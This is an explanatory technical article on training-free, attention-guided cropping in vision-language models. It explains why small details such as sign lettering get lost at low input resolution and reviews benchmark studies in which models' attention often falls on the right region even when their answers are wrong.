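# Attention-guided cropping without training in vision-language models that look at the right place but misread small details

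## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what happens to a small object

Attention-guided cropping is a technique for improving a vision-language model's answers to questions about small parts of an image, such as the lettering on a distant sign or the color of one scarf in a crowd. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input (many papers call it a multimodal large language model, or MLLM). The technique uses the model's internal signals to choose a region of the image, enlarges that region, and asks the question again with the enlargement added. Researchers call such methods training-free because they don't change the model's weights.

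Attention-guided cropping is meant to help vision-language models with small details, which they misread more often than large ones. It could work because the models' internal signals often mark the right spot even when the answer is wrong. The way a model gets from an image to an answer explains how it can locate a detail and still misread it.

### From pixels to the first word

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps from image to answer. First, software resizes the image and cuts it into a grid of N by N patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. Second, a small network called the connector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. Third, the visual tokens go before the tokens of the question, and a fixed opening for the answer goes after the question. Fourth,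 the language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, outputs one as the first token of the answer, and repeats the process for the next token.

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but much of the work on cropping uses it because its layout is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented this open model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and it accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels divide the image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The connector handles each patch vector separately, so there are also 576 visual tokens, one per patch. The encoder has 24 layers and the 7-billion-parameter language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

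BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, also common in this literature, don't keep this one-to-one match. Their connector condenses the patches into a fixed number of tokens, each of which can draw on the whole image, so tracing a token back to a place in the image takes an extra step.

The language model never receives the pixels, whatever the design. If a detail is missing from the visual tokens, the model can only predict it from context.

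### Attention, attention maps and gradients

Attention is the operation by which one token takes in information from others. At every layer the model computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where q is the query, k the key and d the length of these vectors. A query and a key that align well produce a large weight, and the weights that a token hands out sum to 1. The token then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs this operation several times in parallel, with different learned queries, keys and values; each parallel copy is a head. In the language model a token can draw only on itself and on tokens before it. The position where the answer starts comes after the image and the question, so it can draw on both.

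Zhang and colleagues measure the attention weights at that position, from the starting answer token to every visual token, and average them over the heads of a layer. For LLaVA-1.5 this gives 576 numbers per layer. Arranged on the 24-by-24 grid, they form an attention map, which shows how the weight is distributed across the image. For models with a condensing connector, they multiply these weights by the connector's attention from each token to the patches.

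An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector enters the weighted sum, but not what information that vector contains. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large weight whatever the question and carry little content. A patch can also receive a large weight even when the sign in it is too blurred to read. The attention map would then mark the right location, but the model could still answer incorrectly.

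Gradients measure sensitivity. Let v be the logarithm of the probability of the model's preferred first answer token. The gradient of v with respect to one attention weight is the rate at which v changes as that weight increases and everything else stays fixed. A positive gradient means that giving that patch slightly more weight would make the model more certain of its answer, and a negative gradient means it would make the model less certain. The gradient of v can also be taken with respect to a pixel, where it measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect v. This calculation doesn't require attention weights.

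Gradients describe tiny changes, so they can mislead about large ones, such as blanking out a whole region. They also relate to the answer the model prefers, even if it is wrong. If the model is about to answer "white" for a bird that is an egret, the gradient marks what supports "white". That is often the bird, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

### A sign of 60 by 60 pixels

Plain resizing of a 2246 by 1582 pixel photograph to 336 by 336 shrinks a 60 by 60 pixel street sign to about 9 by 13 pixels. A patch is 14 by 14 pixels, so the sign covers about 0.6 of one patch's area. Some software pads the photograph to a square before shrinking it, which reduces this to about 0.4. The sign usually straddles a border between patches, so it shares two or more of them with whatever is behind it.

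If we crop a square of 300 by 300 pixels around the sign and resize it to 336 by 336, the sign measures 67 by 67 pixels and covers about 23 patches, roughly forty times as many as before.

The crop gives the encoder more of the original pixels and represents the sign with more tokens. Enlarging the blurred 9-by-13 version instead would separate these two effects, because it would supply the extra tokens without any of the extra pixels.

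Resolving a small object with a finer grid over the whole photograph would take far more computation than adding a crop. Zhang and colleagues calculate that raising the resolution by a factor α on each side turns N² patches into α²N². Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows to the order of α⁴N⁴. Doubling the side takes LLaVA-1.5 from 576 patches to 2,304 and multiplies the comparisons by 16. To give the street sign its 23 patches without a crop, the full photograph would need roughly 22,700 patches and about 1,560 times the comparisons, whereas the crop adds 576 tokens.

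Total compute grows less steeply than this, because the compute for the other parts of a layer grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Designers can also reduce the compute used by attention itself. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, did this for large images by limiting attention in the encoder to windows. Still, most of the compute for a finer grid goes to areas such as sky and pavement.

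### Tiles and pixel budgets

Newer models do accept larger images, in one of two ways.

The first is to cut the image into tiles and encode each one separately. Liu and colleagues tried this in a variant, LLaVA-1.5-HD, which splits the image into up to six tiles of 224 by 224 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. Adding the copy raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of multimodal ability, from 31.9 to 35.1. *ZoomEye* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents the general scheme, AnyRes, as a list of token blocks [v₀, v₁, …, vₐ], where v₀ comes from the whole image and the others come from the *a* tiles, up to some maximum. With plain resizing, *a* = 0. InternVL3, a more recent tiling model, uses tiles of 448 by 448 pixels with 256 tokens each, plus a thumbnail.

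The other way is to set a pixel budget instead of a fixed grid, as the Qwen models have done since Qwen2-VL. Their software rounds the image's dimensions to fit a whole number of tokens and shrinks the image only if it exceeds a maximum number of pixels. The token count therefore changes in small steps, whereas InternVL's changes by a whole tile at a time. Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and 32 by 32 in Qwen3-VL, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 1,024 and 784 tokens respectively, according to *VTCBench* (2025).

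The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mechanism, DeepStack, that feeds features from several layers of the vision encoder into several layers of the language model. In Qwen's version, these features share the grid and token count of the main input, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, so they do not sample the image any more finely.

Applied to the photograph with the street sign, the rules work out as follows.

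| Model and setting | Visual tokens in total | Tokens' worth of area on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, whole photograph | 576 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3, at most 12 tiles | 1,792 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, budget of 0.2 megapixels | about 250 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no shrinking | about 4,500 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, crop of 300 by 300 pixels | 576 | 23 |

InternVL3 does worse than its 12-tile limit would suggest because its software picks the tile grid whose proportions best match the image. Here that grid is 3 by 2, which uses only half of the 12 tiles. The two Qwen rows show the same model with different settings, so the user partly controls the resolution of the first pass (the initial processing of the whole image). Even without any shrinking, the sign gets fewer than 5 of about 4,500 tokens.

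Measurements on real test images agree with this account. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL with a budget of 0.2 megapixels on V*, a test set of high-resolution photographs. The target and a margin around it typically took up 4 of about 247 image tokens. When they cropped and enlarged that region, it took up 256.

### The test sets

Seven test sets recur in this literature, and they differ a good deal in how small their targets are.

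*Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019) introduced TextVQA, a dataset of questions that require reading text in everyday photographs. It has 28,408 images and 45,336 questions, each with ten human answers, according to *Towards Models that Can See and Read* (2023). Zhang and colleagues marked by hand where the answers appear in its validation set and kept the 4,370 question-image pairs with a single clear location. Scores on TextVQA are not always comparable because some evaluations also give the model a transcript from separate text-recognition software. LLaVA-1.5 scores 59.8% with the transcript and 47.8% without it.

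The V* benchmark (also called V*Bench), introduced by Wu and Xie (2023) in *V\**, has 191 photographs averaging 2246 by 1582 pixels. Of its questions, 115 ask about an attribute such as color or material, and 76 ask about the relative position of two objects. People answer 98.95% correctly, compared with about 36% for random guessing. However, *Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution* (2025) checked sample questions by hand and found that a person could answer most of those from V* at around 1K resolution, without the full-size image.

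HR-Bench 8K uses even larger images. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected 200 images of about 8K resolution for it in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*. Half have questions about a single object, and half have questions about how objects relate to each other. People score 87%. HR-Bench 4K contains the same images cropped around the relevant objects, which keeps all the evidence but removes some of the surroundings. Each question has four options and runs four times with the options rotated, which makes 800 samples (*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, 2026).

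*Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions on six kinds of fine detail. Strong models wrote the questions from small crops, and people checked them. Each question comes with both the full image and the crop that contains the answer, so the difference between a model's scores on the two measures how much worse it does when it has to work from the full image.

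The last two sets are less specialized. POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. In half of the questions, the object is absent. According to *Nullu* (2024), the absent objects are random ones, common ones, or ones that tend to appear alongside what is in the picture. POPE therefore tests whether a method leads a model to report things that are not there. Visual CoT, by Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), contains 438,000 question-answer pairs from twelve older datasets, each with a box around the relevant region. The boxes fill 13.2% of the image on average, while the street sign above fills 0.1%, so a good average score on Visual CoT is weak evidence of how well a method handles targets of that size.

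### Finding or reading

A model that gets the street sign wrong may have failed to find the sign or failed to read it. Zhang and colleagues ask whether small objects are hard to locate in a larger image, or whether their details are hard to perceive once located. Localizing means finding the part of the image that holds the evidence, and perceiving means reading correctly what that part shows.

A wrong answer alone seldom shows whether the model failed to find the detail or failed to read it, because the model does both in the same pass through the same layers. Occasionally the mistake gives a hint. Asked about lettering in one picture, BLIP-2 answered "ama" where the correct answer was "moma", which is hard to explain unless it was drawing on the right word.

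A model can probably find some objects that are too small for it to read, because finding an object takes less detail than reading it. A pale blob on a pole beside a road is enough to find a street sign, and the rest of the scene narrows down where to look. Telling one street name from another requires letter strokes that an image of 9 by 13 pixels cannot hold. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 training study in which localization tolerated several times more compression of the visual tokens than recognition did.

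The right remedy depends on whether models mostly fail to find small details or to read them. If they mostly fail to find them, their own attention would be a poor guide for cropping because the method would enlarge the wrong part of the image, and a separate detector or a systematic search would work better. If they mostly fail to read them, the model already has the location, and enlarging that spot may be enough. It may not be, however, because the detail could already be present in the visual tokens and receive attention, yet still have no effect on the answer.

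## Accuracy falls as the target gets smaller, and a crop restores it

The idea of cropping around small details goes back to a few experiments with BLIP-2. In *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) asked the model about a small street sign, a white bird and some lettering, then repeated each question as they cropped the photograph more tightly around the target. The probability of the correct answer rose as the crop tightened. Asked for the type of bird, BLIP-2 first answered "white" and then, with a tighter crop, "egret", so the first error came from a lack of visual detail rather than a failure to interpret the question.

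Zero-shot visual question answering means answering questions about images without training examples from the task. It appeals to people in fields such as medicine and remote sensing, where labeled data is expensive and misreading small details could do real harm.

The group measured this weakness by sorting the 5,000 validation questions of TextVQA by how much of the image the answer covers. They had no boxes marking the answers, so they used the box that text-recognition software drew around the text that most resembled the human answer. One version of BLIP-2 scored 36.81% on large answers and 19.91% on small ones. Adding a crop around the box raised the score on small answers to 32.06% and cut the gap from 17 points to 7. A second version of BLIP-2, with a different language model, gained 8 points on small answers from the crop and nothing on large ones.

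They also collected 109 questions about other kinds of small details, and cropping raised accuracy on these from 33.94% to 42.29%. This gain is weaker evidence than it looks because they picked the questions from ones that BLIP-2 got wrong, so almost any change to its answers would tend to raise the score. They end the paper by saying that the cause of the limitation is unknown.

### Five models on TextVQA

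In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement with more models and better boxes. For each of their 4,370 hand-marked questions, they divided the answer box's area by the image's area. Small targets cover less than 0.5% of the image (773 questions), medium ones from 0.5% up to 5% (2,411), and large ones 5% or more (1,186). They chose TextVQA partly because text is harder to guess from the rest of the scene than an object's type or color is.

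A small target that takes up 0.5% of the image covers fewer than 3 of the 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5's grid, and little more than one of the 256 in BLIP-2's.

In the second part of the study, Zhang and colleagues intervened by giving the model a crop along with the full image. For each question, they cut out the smallest square that contains the answer box and resized it to the model's input resolution. This is an oracle crop, meaning that it comes from the human annotation and the model doesn't have to locate the answer itself. The table gives accuracy in percent.

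| Model | Small | Small, with crop | Medium | Medium, with crop | Large | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 | 55.76 | 19.57 | 52.02 | 36.32 | 45.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79 | 69.60 | 30.58 | 61.56 | 45.30 | 53.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 | 69.95 | 47.74 | 65.36 | 50.65 | 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 | 70.35 | 65.09 | 75.49 | 68.60 | 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 | 75.63 | 72.81 | 81.32 | 69.17 | 71.72 |

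Without a crop, every model does worse on small targets than on medium ones. From large to small targets, accuracy drops about 24 points for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and 11 to 12 points for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. According to Zhang and colleagues, the last two models had trained on TextVQA's training set, so familiarity with the task reduces the drop but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-4o departs from this pattern by scoring lower on large targets than on medium ones, but its accuracy still drops 7 points from medium to small.

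The crop helps all five models in all three groups, and by far the most on small targets, where the gain is 44 points for BLIP-2, 48 for InstructBLIP, 31 for LLaVA-1.5, 14 for Qwen-VL and 10 for GPT-4o. Among the four open models, those with the lowest input resolution gain the most (224 pixels a side for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, 336 for LLaVA-1.5, 448 for Qwen-VL). We would expect this if lost resolution were the problem, although these models also differ in their training.

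All the models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't describe current systems.

### What the crop proves about size

The gaps between the groups could have nothing to do with size. Photographs with small text may be blurrier or more cluttered, or people may ask harder questions about them. The crop makes these explanations much less plausible, because it changes only how the target is presented and keeps the question, photograph and model the same. If the small-text questions were hard for some unrelated reason, enlarging the text shouldn't help so much.

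With the crop, four of the five models do better on small targets than on large ones. So the questions about small text don't seem to be harder in themselves, and the accuracy gaps without a crop may understate the effect of size.

But "size" here combines several factors, because the crop adds pixels and tokens and also removes the surroundings. Ge and colleagues later designed an experiment to separate these factors.

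The oracle crop also reveals part of the answer. Its boundaries come from the answer box, so a model that copies the most prominent text in the crop will often be right. The gains on large targets roughly indicate how much this helps. LLaVA-1.5 gains 6 points on text that already covered at least a twentieth of the image, and better legibility probably explains only some of that. The effect may be larger for small targets, since their photographs tend to contain more competing text. Zhang and colleagues compared the crop with no crop, and a crop of a random region would have been a useful second comparison.

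The experiment also cannot show whether the model failed to find the text or failed to read it, because cropping fixes both problems. The group therefore measured how much attention falls inside the answer box when the model is wrong.

### Size apart from blur, clutter and position

*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, first confirmed the size effect for seven models on TextVQA and on GQA, a set of questions about objects in everyday scenes. In the fifth of TextVQA with the smallest answers, the answer text occupied only 26 to 80 pixels after the image was shrunk to 224 by 224. Each of those photographs held about 15 other pieces of text, compared with about 8 in the fifth with the largest answers. Small targets in real photographs are therefore blurrier and surrounded by more competing text.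 The paper also reports tests on artificial images, which are cleaner because the experimenter can change one property at a time.

To separate these factors, they had five open models read random 3-, 5- or 7-digit numbers on a white background. The models were BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and Fuyu-8B, which feeds image patches to its language model without a separate vision encoder. They scored the answers by string similarity, so nearly correct readings got partial credit.

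To test the effect of image quality, they shrank the digits and then enlarged them again, which removes detail but leaves their size in the image unchanged. Scores rose steeply as the font size at which the digits were sampled went from 4 to 8, then leveled off. The threshold was the same for all five models and all three lengths, and is roughly where people start being able to read the digits too.

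To test size, they did the reverse. They started with digits at font size 8, just legible, and enlarged them by up to 5.5 times without adding detail. Most of the models read the enlarged digits better, especially the longer numbers. Missing pixels can't explain the difference, since the enlarged digits contain no more information than the originals. The researchers suggest two causes. A larger object spreads over more tokens, which gives the model more room to combine information about it, and the captions these models learn from mostly describe the big things in a picture.

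Qwen-VL-Chat, however, read small digits as well as large ones. It had trained on about 25 million text-reading examples. So the weakness isn't inherent to this kind of model, at least for plain digits. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy also changed little with digit size, so enlarging already legible text does little for it. Its 31-point gain on TextVQA more likely came from restored pixels and the removal of other text.

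Models can misread a small number surrounded by others even when they can read it alone. When the researchers labeled the target number "a" and scattered up to nine other labeled numbers around it, every model's performance fell. Qwen-VL-Chat read the target perfectly at font size 12 with any number of distractors, but its accuracy fell by 10 points at size 8.

Accuracy also depended on the target's position. With nine distractors, Qwen-VL-Chat's score varied by 58 points depending on where in the image the target was. In four of the five models, a number that straddled a vertical border between patches was easier to read than one that sat wholly inside a patch. Splitting the number gives it a second token, which may outweigh the harm of cutting it in two. Horizontal borders, which cut through every digit, helped only LLaVA-1.5. The journal version, *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal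 LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reports that moving an object by a few pixels can sharply reduce accuracy. Some of the benefit of any particular crop may therefore come from where the target happens to fall on the patch grid.

*The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) introduces FineSightBench, a benchmark for testing how small a target can be before models fail to recognize it. It places letters, shapes and objects of 4 to 48 pixels on a 448-by-448 canvas, a size chosen because most open models take inputs of 224 to 448 pixels. Recognition improved with size up to about 12 pixels and then leveled off. A 12-pixel square would fit inside a single 14-by-14 patch and covers 0.07% of the canvas, far below the 0.5% that counts as small in the TextVQA study. The two results are compatible, since a word in a photograph has to fit several letters into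 its box. When the task was counting, ordering or spatial reasoning, the models kept making mistakes on targets well above 12 pixels, so a crop that makes each object legible won't necessarily fix a wrong count.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 can read much smaller targets, but the effect persists. *SEE* (Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3.5-4B gets the color of a glove wrong when the glove covers 0.009% of the image, but gets it right after zooming in.

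In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how small a text seven recent models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba could read. Each image shows a random five-character code on a gray background, with a thick red ring that makes it easy to find, so the only difficulty is reading it. On images of 1024 by 768 pixels, the smallest capitals each model could read at least half the time were 6 pixels high or less. On images of 8000 by 6000, that minimum height rose from 4.2 to 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 4.2 to 13.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

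The reason is mostly that online services shrink large images before the model receives them. Claude provides a neat check, because its newer size limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as its older one on very large images. If shrinking were the whole explanation, the smallest readable text should differ by the same factor. On the largest images, it differed by 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5. (On images half as wide the factor was about 1.55, so the match isn't perfect.)

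Vohra and Xu then asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. They compared sending the unmodified photograph with sending an overview plus four or nine tiles cut from it. The tiles raised accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7% for Haiku 5.5, from 72.4% to 83.5% for Sonnet 5.5, and from 68.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, but mainly because OpenAI's default setting had rejected 215 of the photographs as too large.

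Claude received about half of the photographs at full size, so for these the tiles restored no lost pixels. The tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measured size in visual tokens instead of pixels. They asked twelve models to mark every instance of a given symbol, which tests whether a model can find the symbol as well as recognize it. Given the same images at three increasing token budgets, Gemini 3.8 found 44%, 54% and 71% of the targets that were 8 pixels wide.

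The target width that models need, measured in image tokens, is falling quickly. Gemini 3.8 needed targets 0.76 tokens wide to reach 90% recall and precision, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29 with the same number of tokens per image. Accuracy also depends on the number of targets in one call. With target size fixed, Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96.

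Shi and colleagues also tried splitting architectural drawings into overlapping views that show the symbols at least as large as they appear in the whole drawing. Recall rose from 62% to 90% for Gemini 3.8 and from 85% to 98% for Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 already found 97% of the symbols in the whole drawings, so it had little room to improve.

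## Measuring attention on the right region when the answer is wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured where the attention of four models fell on the TextVQA photographs to find out whether models fail to find small text or fail to read it. Attention favored the region containing the correct answer about as strongly when the models answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. The researchers concluded that the models mainly have trouble perceiving small details, not locating them. Their measurement is useful, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

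### From attention weights to the attention ratio

The measurement starts from the attention map of one layer. Let s(t) be the attention weight from the position where the answer begins to visual token t, averaged over heads. In LLaVA-1.5 these weights already form the map. For the models with a condensing connector (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL), let c(t, p) be the connector's attention weight from token t to patch p, again averaged over heads. The attention that reaches patch p is then

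A(p) = Σₜ s(t) · c(t, p)

Zhang and colleagues assign the attention each token receives to the image patches that token took information from. They compute a map for every pairing of a language-model layer with a connector layer, which gives 144 maps per question for BLIP-2, 192 for InstructBLIP, and 32 each for Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5.

These raw maps can mislead because attention sinks draw a large weight whatever the question. The researchers therefore run the model again on the same image with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They divide the first map by the second, patch by patch:

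R(p) = A(p) for the question / A(p) for the description

Relative attention is the attention a patch receives for the question divided by the attention it receives when the model is asked for a general description. A value above 1 means that the patch receives more attention for the question. An attention sink that receives the same weight both times has a value of 1.

The last step compares regions. Let R(B) be the sum of R(p) over the patches in the box B around the true answer. Then

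attention ratio = R(B) / average of R(B′) over all boxes B′ of the same size

A randomly placed box scores 1 on average.

In a simple example, an image has four patches in a row, showing sky, a sign, a car, and road, and a connector condenses them into two visual tokens. The question is about the sign. One attention head gives the two tokens weights of 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.3, so the averages are 0.3 and 0.2. (The other half of the attention goes to text.) The first token draws mostly on the sky, with connector weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four patches. The second draws mostly on the sign, with weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The sign receives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.17. If the two tokens average 0.4 and 0.1 for the general description, the sign receives 0.11.

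| | Sky | Sign | Car | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for the question | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Attention for the description | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Relative attention | 0.80 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The sky has the most attention in the question's own map, but the sign has the highest relative value after the division. The four relative values average 1.06, so the attention ratio for a one-patch box on the sign is 1.55 / 1.06 = 1.46.

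If the answer had covered both the sign and the car, the ratio would have been 1.10, because a box of two patches has three possible positions here and two of them include the sign. Larger boxes tend to have ratios closer to 1, and a box around the whole image always has a ratio of 1. The example also shows a weakness of relative attention. The road receives the least attention of the four patches but still ranks above the car, because relative attention measures the proportional change in attention rather than the amount.

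### The result, and what it leaves open

In all four models, the average attention ratio over TextVQA was significantly above 1 in most layers, and it was similar for right and wrong answers. (GPT-4o was not part of this test, since outsiders can't read its attention weights.)

Zhang and colleagues interpret the ratio using Markov's inequality, which limits how many values in a set of non-negative numbers can lie far above the average. If the answer's box scores r times the average, at most 1/r of the boxes of that size can score as high. A ratio of 4 therefore guarantees that the answer's box is in the top 25%, but a ratio of 1.2 guarantees only the top 83%.

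The published ratios are also averages over thousands of questions. An average of 1.3 could come from a ratio of 4 on one question in ten and a ratio of 1, which is no better than chance, on the other nine.

Even on a single question, the box around the answer can get more attention than average without being the most attended region. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 patches, a sign could have 1.5 times the average relative attention while thirty other patches have twice the average. The attention ratio would be 1.5, but a crop around the patch with the highest relative attention would miss the sign.

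TextVQA's questions ask about text, but the comparison boxes can lie anywhere in the photograph, including on walls and sky. A model that attended equally to every piece of text would therefore score above 1 without having picked out the right one. The photographs with the smallest answers contain about 15 other pieces of text. Comparing the answer's box with boxes around that other text would show whether the model attends more to the answer than to text in general.

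The similar ratios for right and wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because the highest possible ratio depends on the size of the target. A box that covers a fraction f of the image can't score much above 1/f, so the ceiling is roughly 200 for a target that covers 0.5% of the image and roughly 5 for one that covers 20%. Wrong answers more often concern small targets, which have a higher ceiling. Because the comparison pools targets of all sizes, it could hide a shortage of attention that contributes to the wrong answers.

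Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* and got a lower figure. They examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's errors on POPE's object-existence questions and found attention in a single tight spot on the relevant object in about 15% of them. When the object is absent, there is no right region to attend to.

Attention on the right region also doesn't show that the model read what was there, since the visual tokens may not contain the detail. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that steers attention toward the target during inference. For extremely small targets, the correct answer barely gained probability relative to the alternatives even when attention concentrated on the right spot, because the visual tokens had already lost the detail. This happened mainly at low token budgets, such as LLaVA-1.5's 576. *Seeing but Not Believing*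 (2025) argues that in other cases the evidence may survive in the tokens without determining the answer.

### Do right answers come with more attention?

Other studies have compared attention with accuracy, and they disagree.

*Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that, within a family of models, those that attend more to the target are more accurate on GQA. This compares different models, not right and wrong answers from the same model, so better models may simply be better at both attending and answering. In the same paper, scaling down attention on the relevant region during inference clearly lowered accuracy, so the model needs that attention to answer well. This is compatible with the finding of Zhang and colleagues, because attention on the right region can be necessary for a right answer and still be present in many wrong ones.

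*Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles whose answer options occupy regions of the image, contradicts them more directly. When models answered correctly, the right option had an attention-share score of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the wrong ones. When they answered incorrectly, there was no such preference. But attention on an option may partly reflect the choice the model is about to make, whereas the box around a word on a sign marks evidence the model needs before it can choose.

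The evidence from medical images is mixed. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compares pairs of scans where a model got one right and the other wrong, and finds remarkably similar attention maps. It suggests looking for the difference in the value vectors that the attention collects. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), however, finds that the attention of medical models aligns poorly with the regions that annotators marked. The similar maps could therefore mean that attention was well placed both times or badly placed both times. The result on TextVQA may not hold for images that look very different from everyday photographs.

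### Attention before and during the answer

Zhang and colleagues measured attention at one position, just before the answer. According to *HiDe* (2025), attention from that position misses some targets when a question involves several, and includes noise unrelated to the question's meaning. Attention from the nouns in the question gave more compact maps.

Hu, Xu and Hu (2026), in *Zoom Where the Answer Looks*, compared attention before and during the answer. They ran three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 300 document questions from Visual CoT, which come with boxes around the evidence. Their measure, evidence mass, is the fraction of the attention on the image that falls inside the evidence box. It is simpler than the attention ratio because it needs no second instruction or comparison boxes. Attention spread evenly over the image would give an evidence mass of 0.040 on these documents.

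The table gives the evidence mass in a fixed band of middle layers, with 196 visual tokens per image. For the last column, the researchers fed the model the correct answer as if the model had written it.

| Model | Before answering | While writing its own answer | While writing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.097 | 0.142 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.145 |

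Before the model answers, the evidence region gets about two and a half times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. This result, from a much newer model, agrees with an attention ratio above 1. About 90% of the attention on the image still goes elsewhere. Once the model starts writing, the evidence region gets about one and a half times as much attention as before.

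The last two columns are nearly identical, although the models got between a third and a half of these questions wrong at this budget. If the errors came from attending to the wrong part of the page, supplying the correct answer should have moved a lot of attention onto the evidence, but it moved almost none. This indirectly supports the claim that the models use the same region for right and wrong answers, without relying on a comparison between easy and hard questions.

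The low figures for attention before the answer partly reflect the choice of layers. In higher layers, attention before the answer was about as well placed as the answer's own attention in the middle layers. These higher layers were 17 to 20 of 28 in the smallest model, and 21 to 24 and 28 to 31 of 36 in the two larger ones. A single measure of a model's attention therefore depends a good deal on which layers are used.

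Hu and colleagues also tested how the precision of attention depends on resolution. They used another 300 questions, supplied the correct answers, and encoded each page with between 98 and 1,568 tokens. To compare the attention maps, they reduced them to the same coarse grid and drew a box around the connected cells near the peak that held at least twice the average attention. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this box covered 54% of the evidence at 98 tokens, 70% at 392 and 83% at 1,568, while growing only from 6% to 9% of the page.

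Over the same range, the share of attention on the evidence barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.27 (these maps are unsmoothed, so the values aren't comparable with those in the table). On the low-resolution page, attention fell in the right area but not on the right cells. Evidence mass alone would not have shown the improvement, and the attention ratio might not have either, since it also adds up attention inside a box.

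Hu and colleagues attribute this to the text being illegible. If they are right, localizing and perceiving are not fully separate abilities, because a model can find the approximate place without being able to read the text but needs to read at least some of it to find the exact spot.

### Attention against written coordinates

Many recent models can also give the coordinates of a bounding box when asked where something is, which provides a second test of whether a model has found the target. *FOCUS* (2025) notes that models frequently give imprecise or hallucinated coordinates for small targets.

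In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked whether attention is better placed than the written box in such cases. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a zoom tool that takes coordinates, ran the model on V*, and collected the questions where its answer was wrong and its box almost entirely missed the target, which they defined as an intersection over union (IoU) below 0.1. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

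For each layer, they then took the average attention per patch inside the true box and inside the box the model had written, and divided each by the average over the whole image. The true box scored higher in the middle layers, but the written box overtook it toward the last layers. They saw the same pattern in Pixel Reasoner, another model that zooms by writing coordinates. They conclude that the model localizes the target correctly and then loses it while producing the coordinates. The late shift could also be a result of settling on the wrong box rather than the cause, but either way the middle layers attended more to the target that the coordinates missed.

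The layer where attention on the target peaked varied from question to question. On Visual CoT, it was most often layer 22 of 36, but in only 19.3% of samples. Attention from a short description of what to look for was better placed than attention from the question itself. However, GPT-5 wrote those descriptions after seeing the image, so they may have contained hints about the target.

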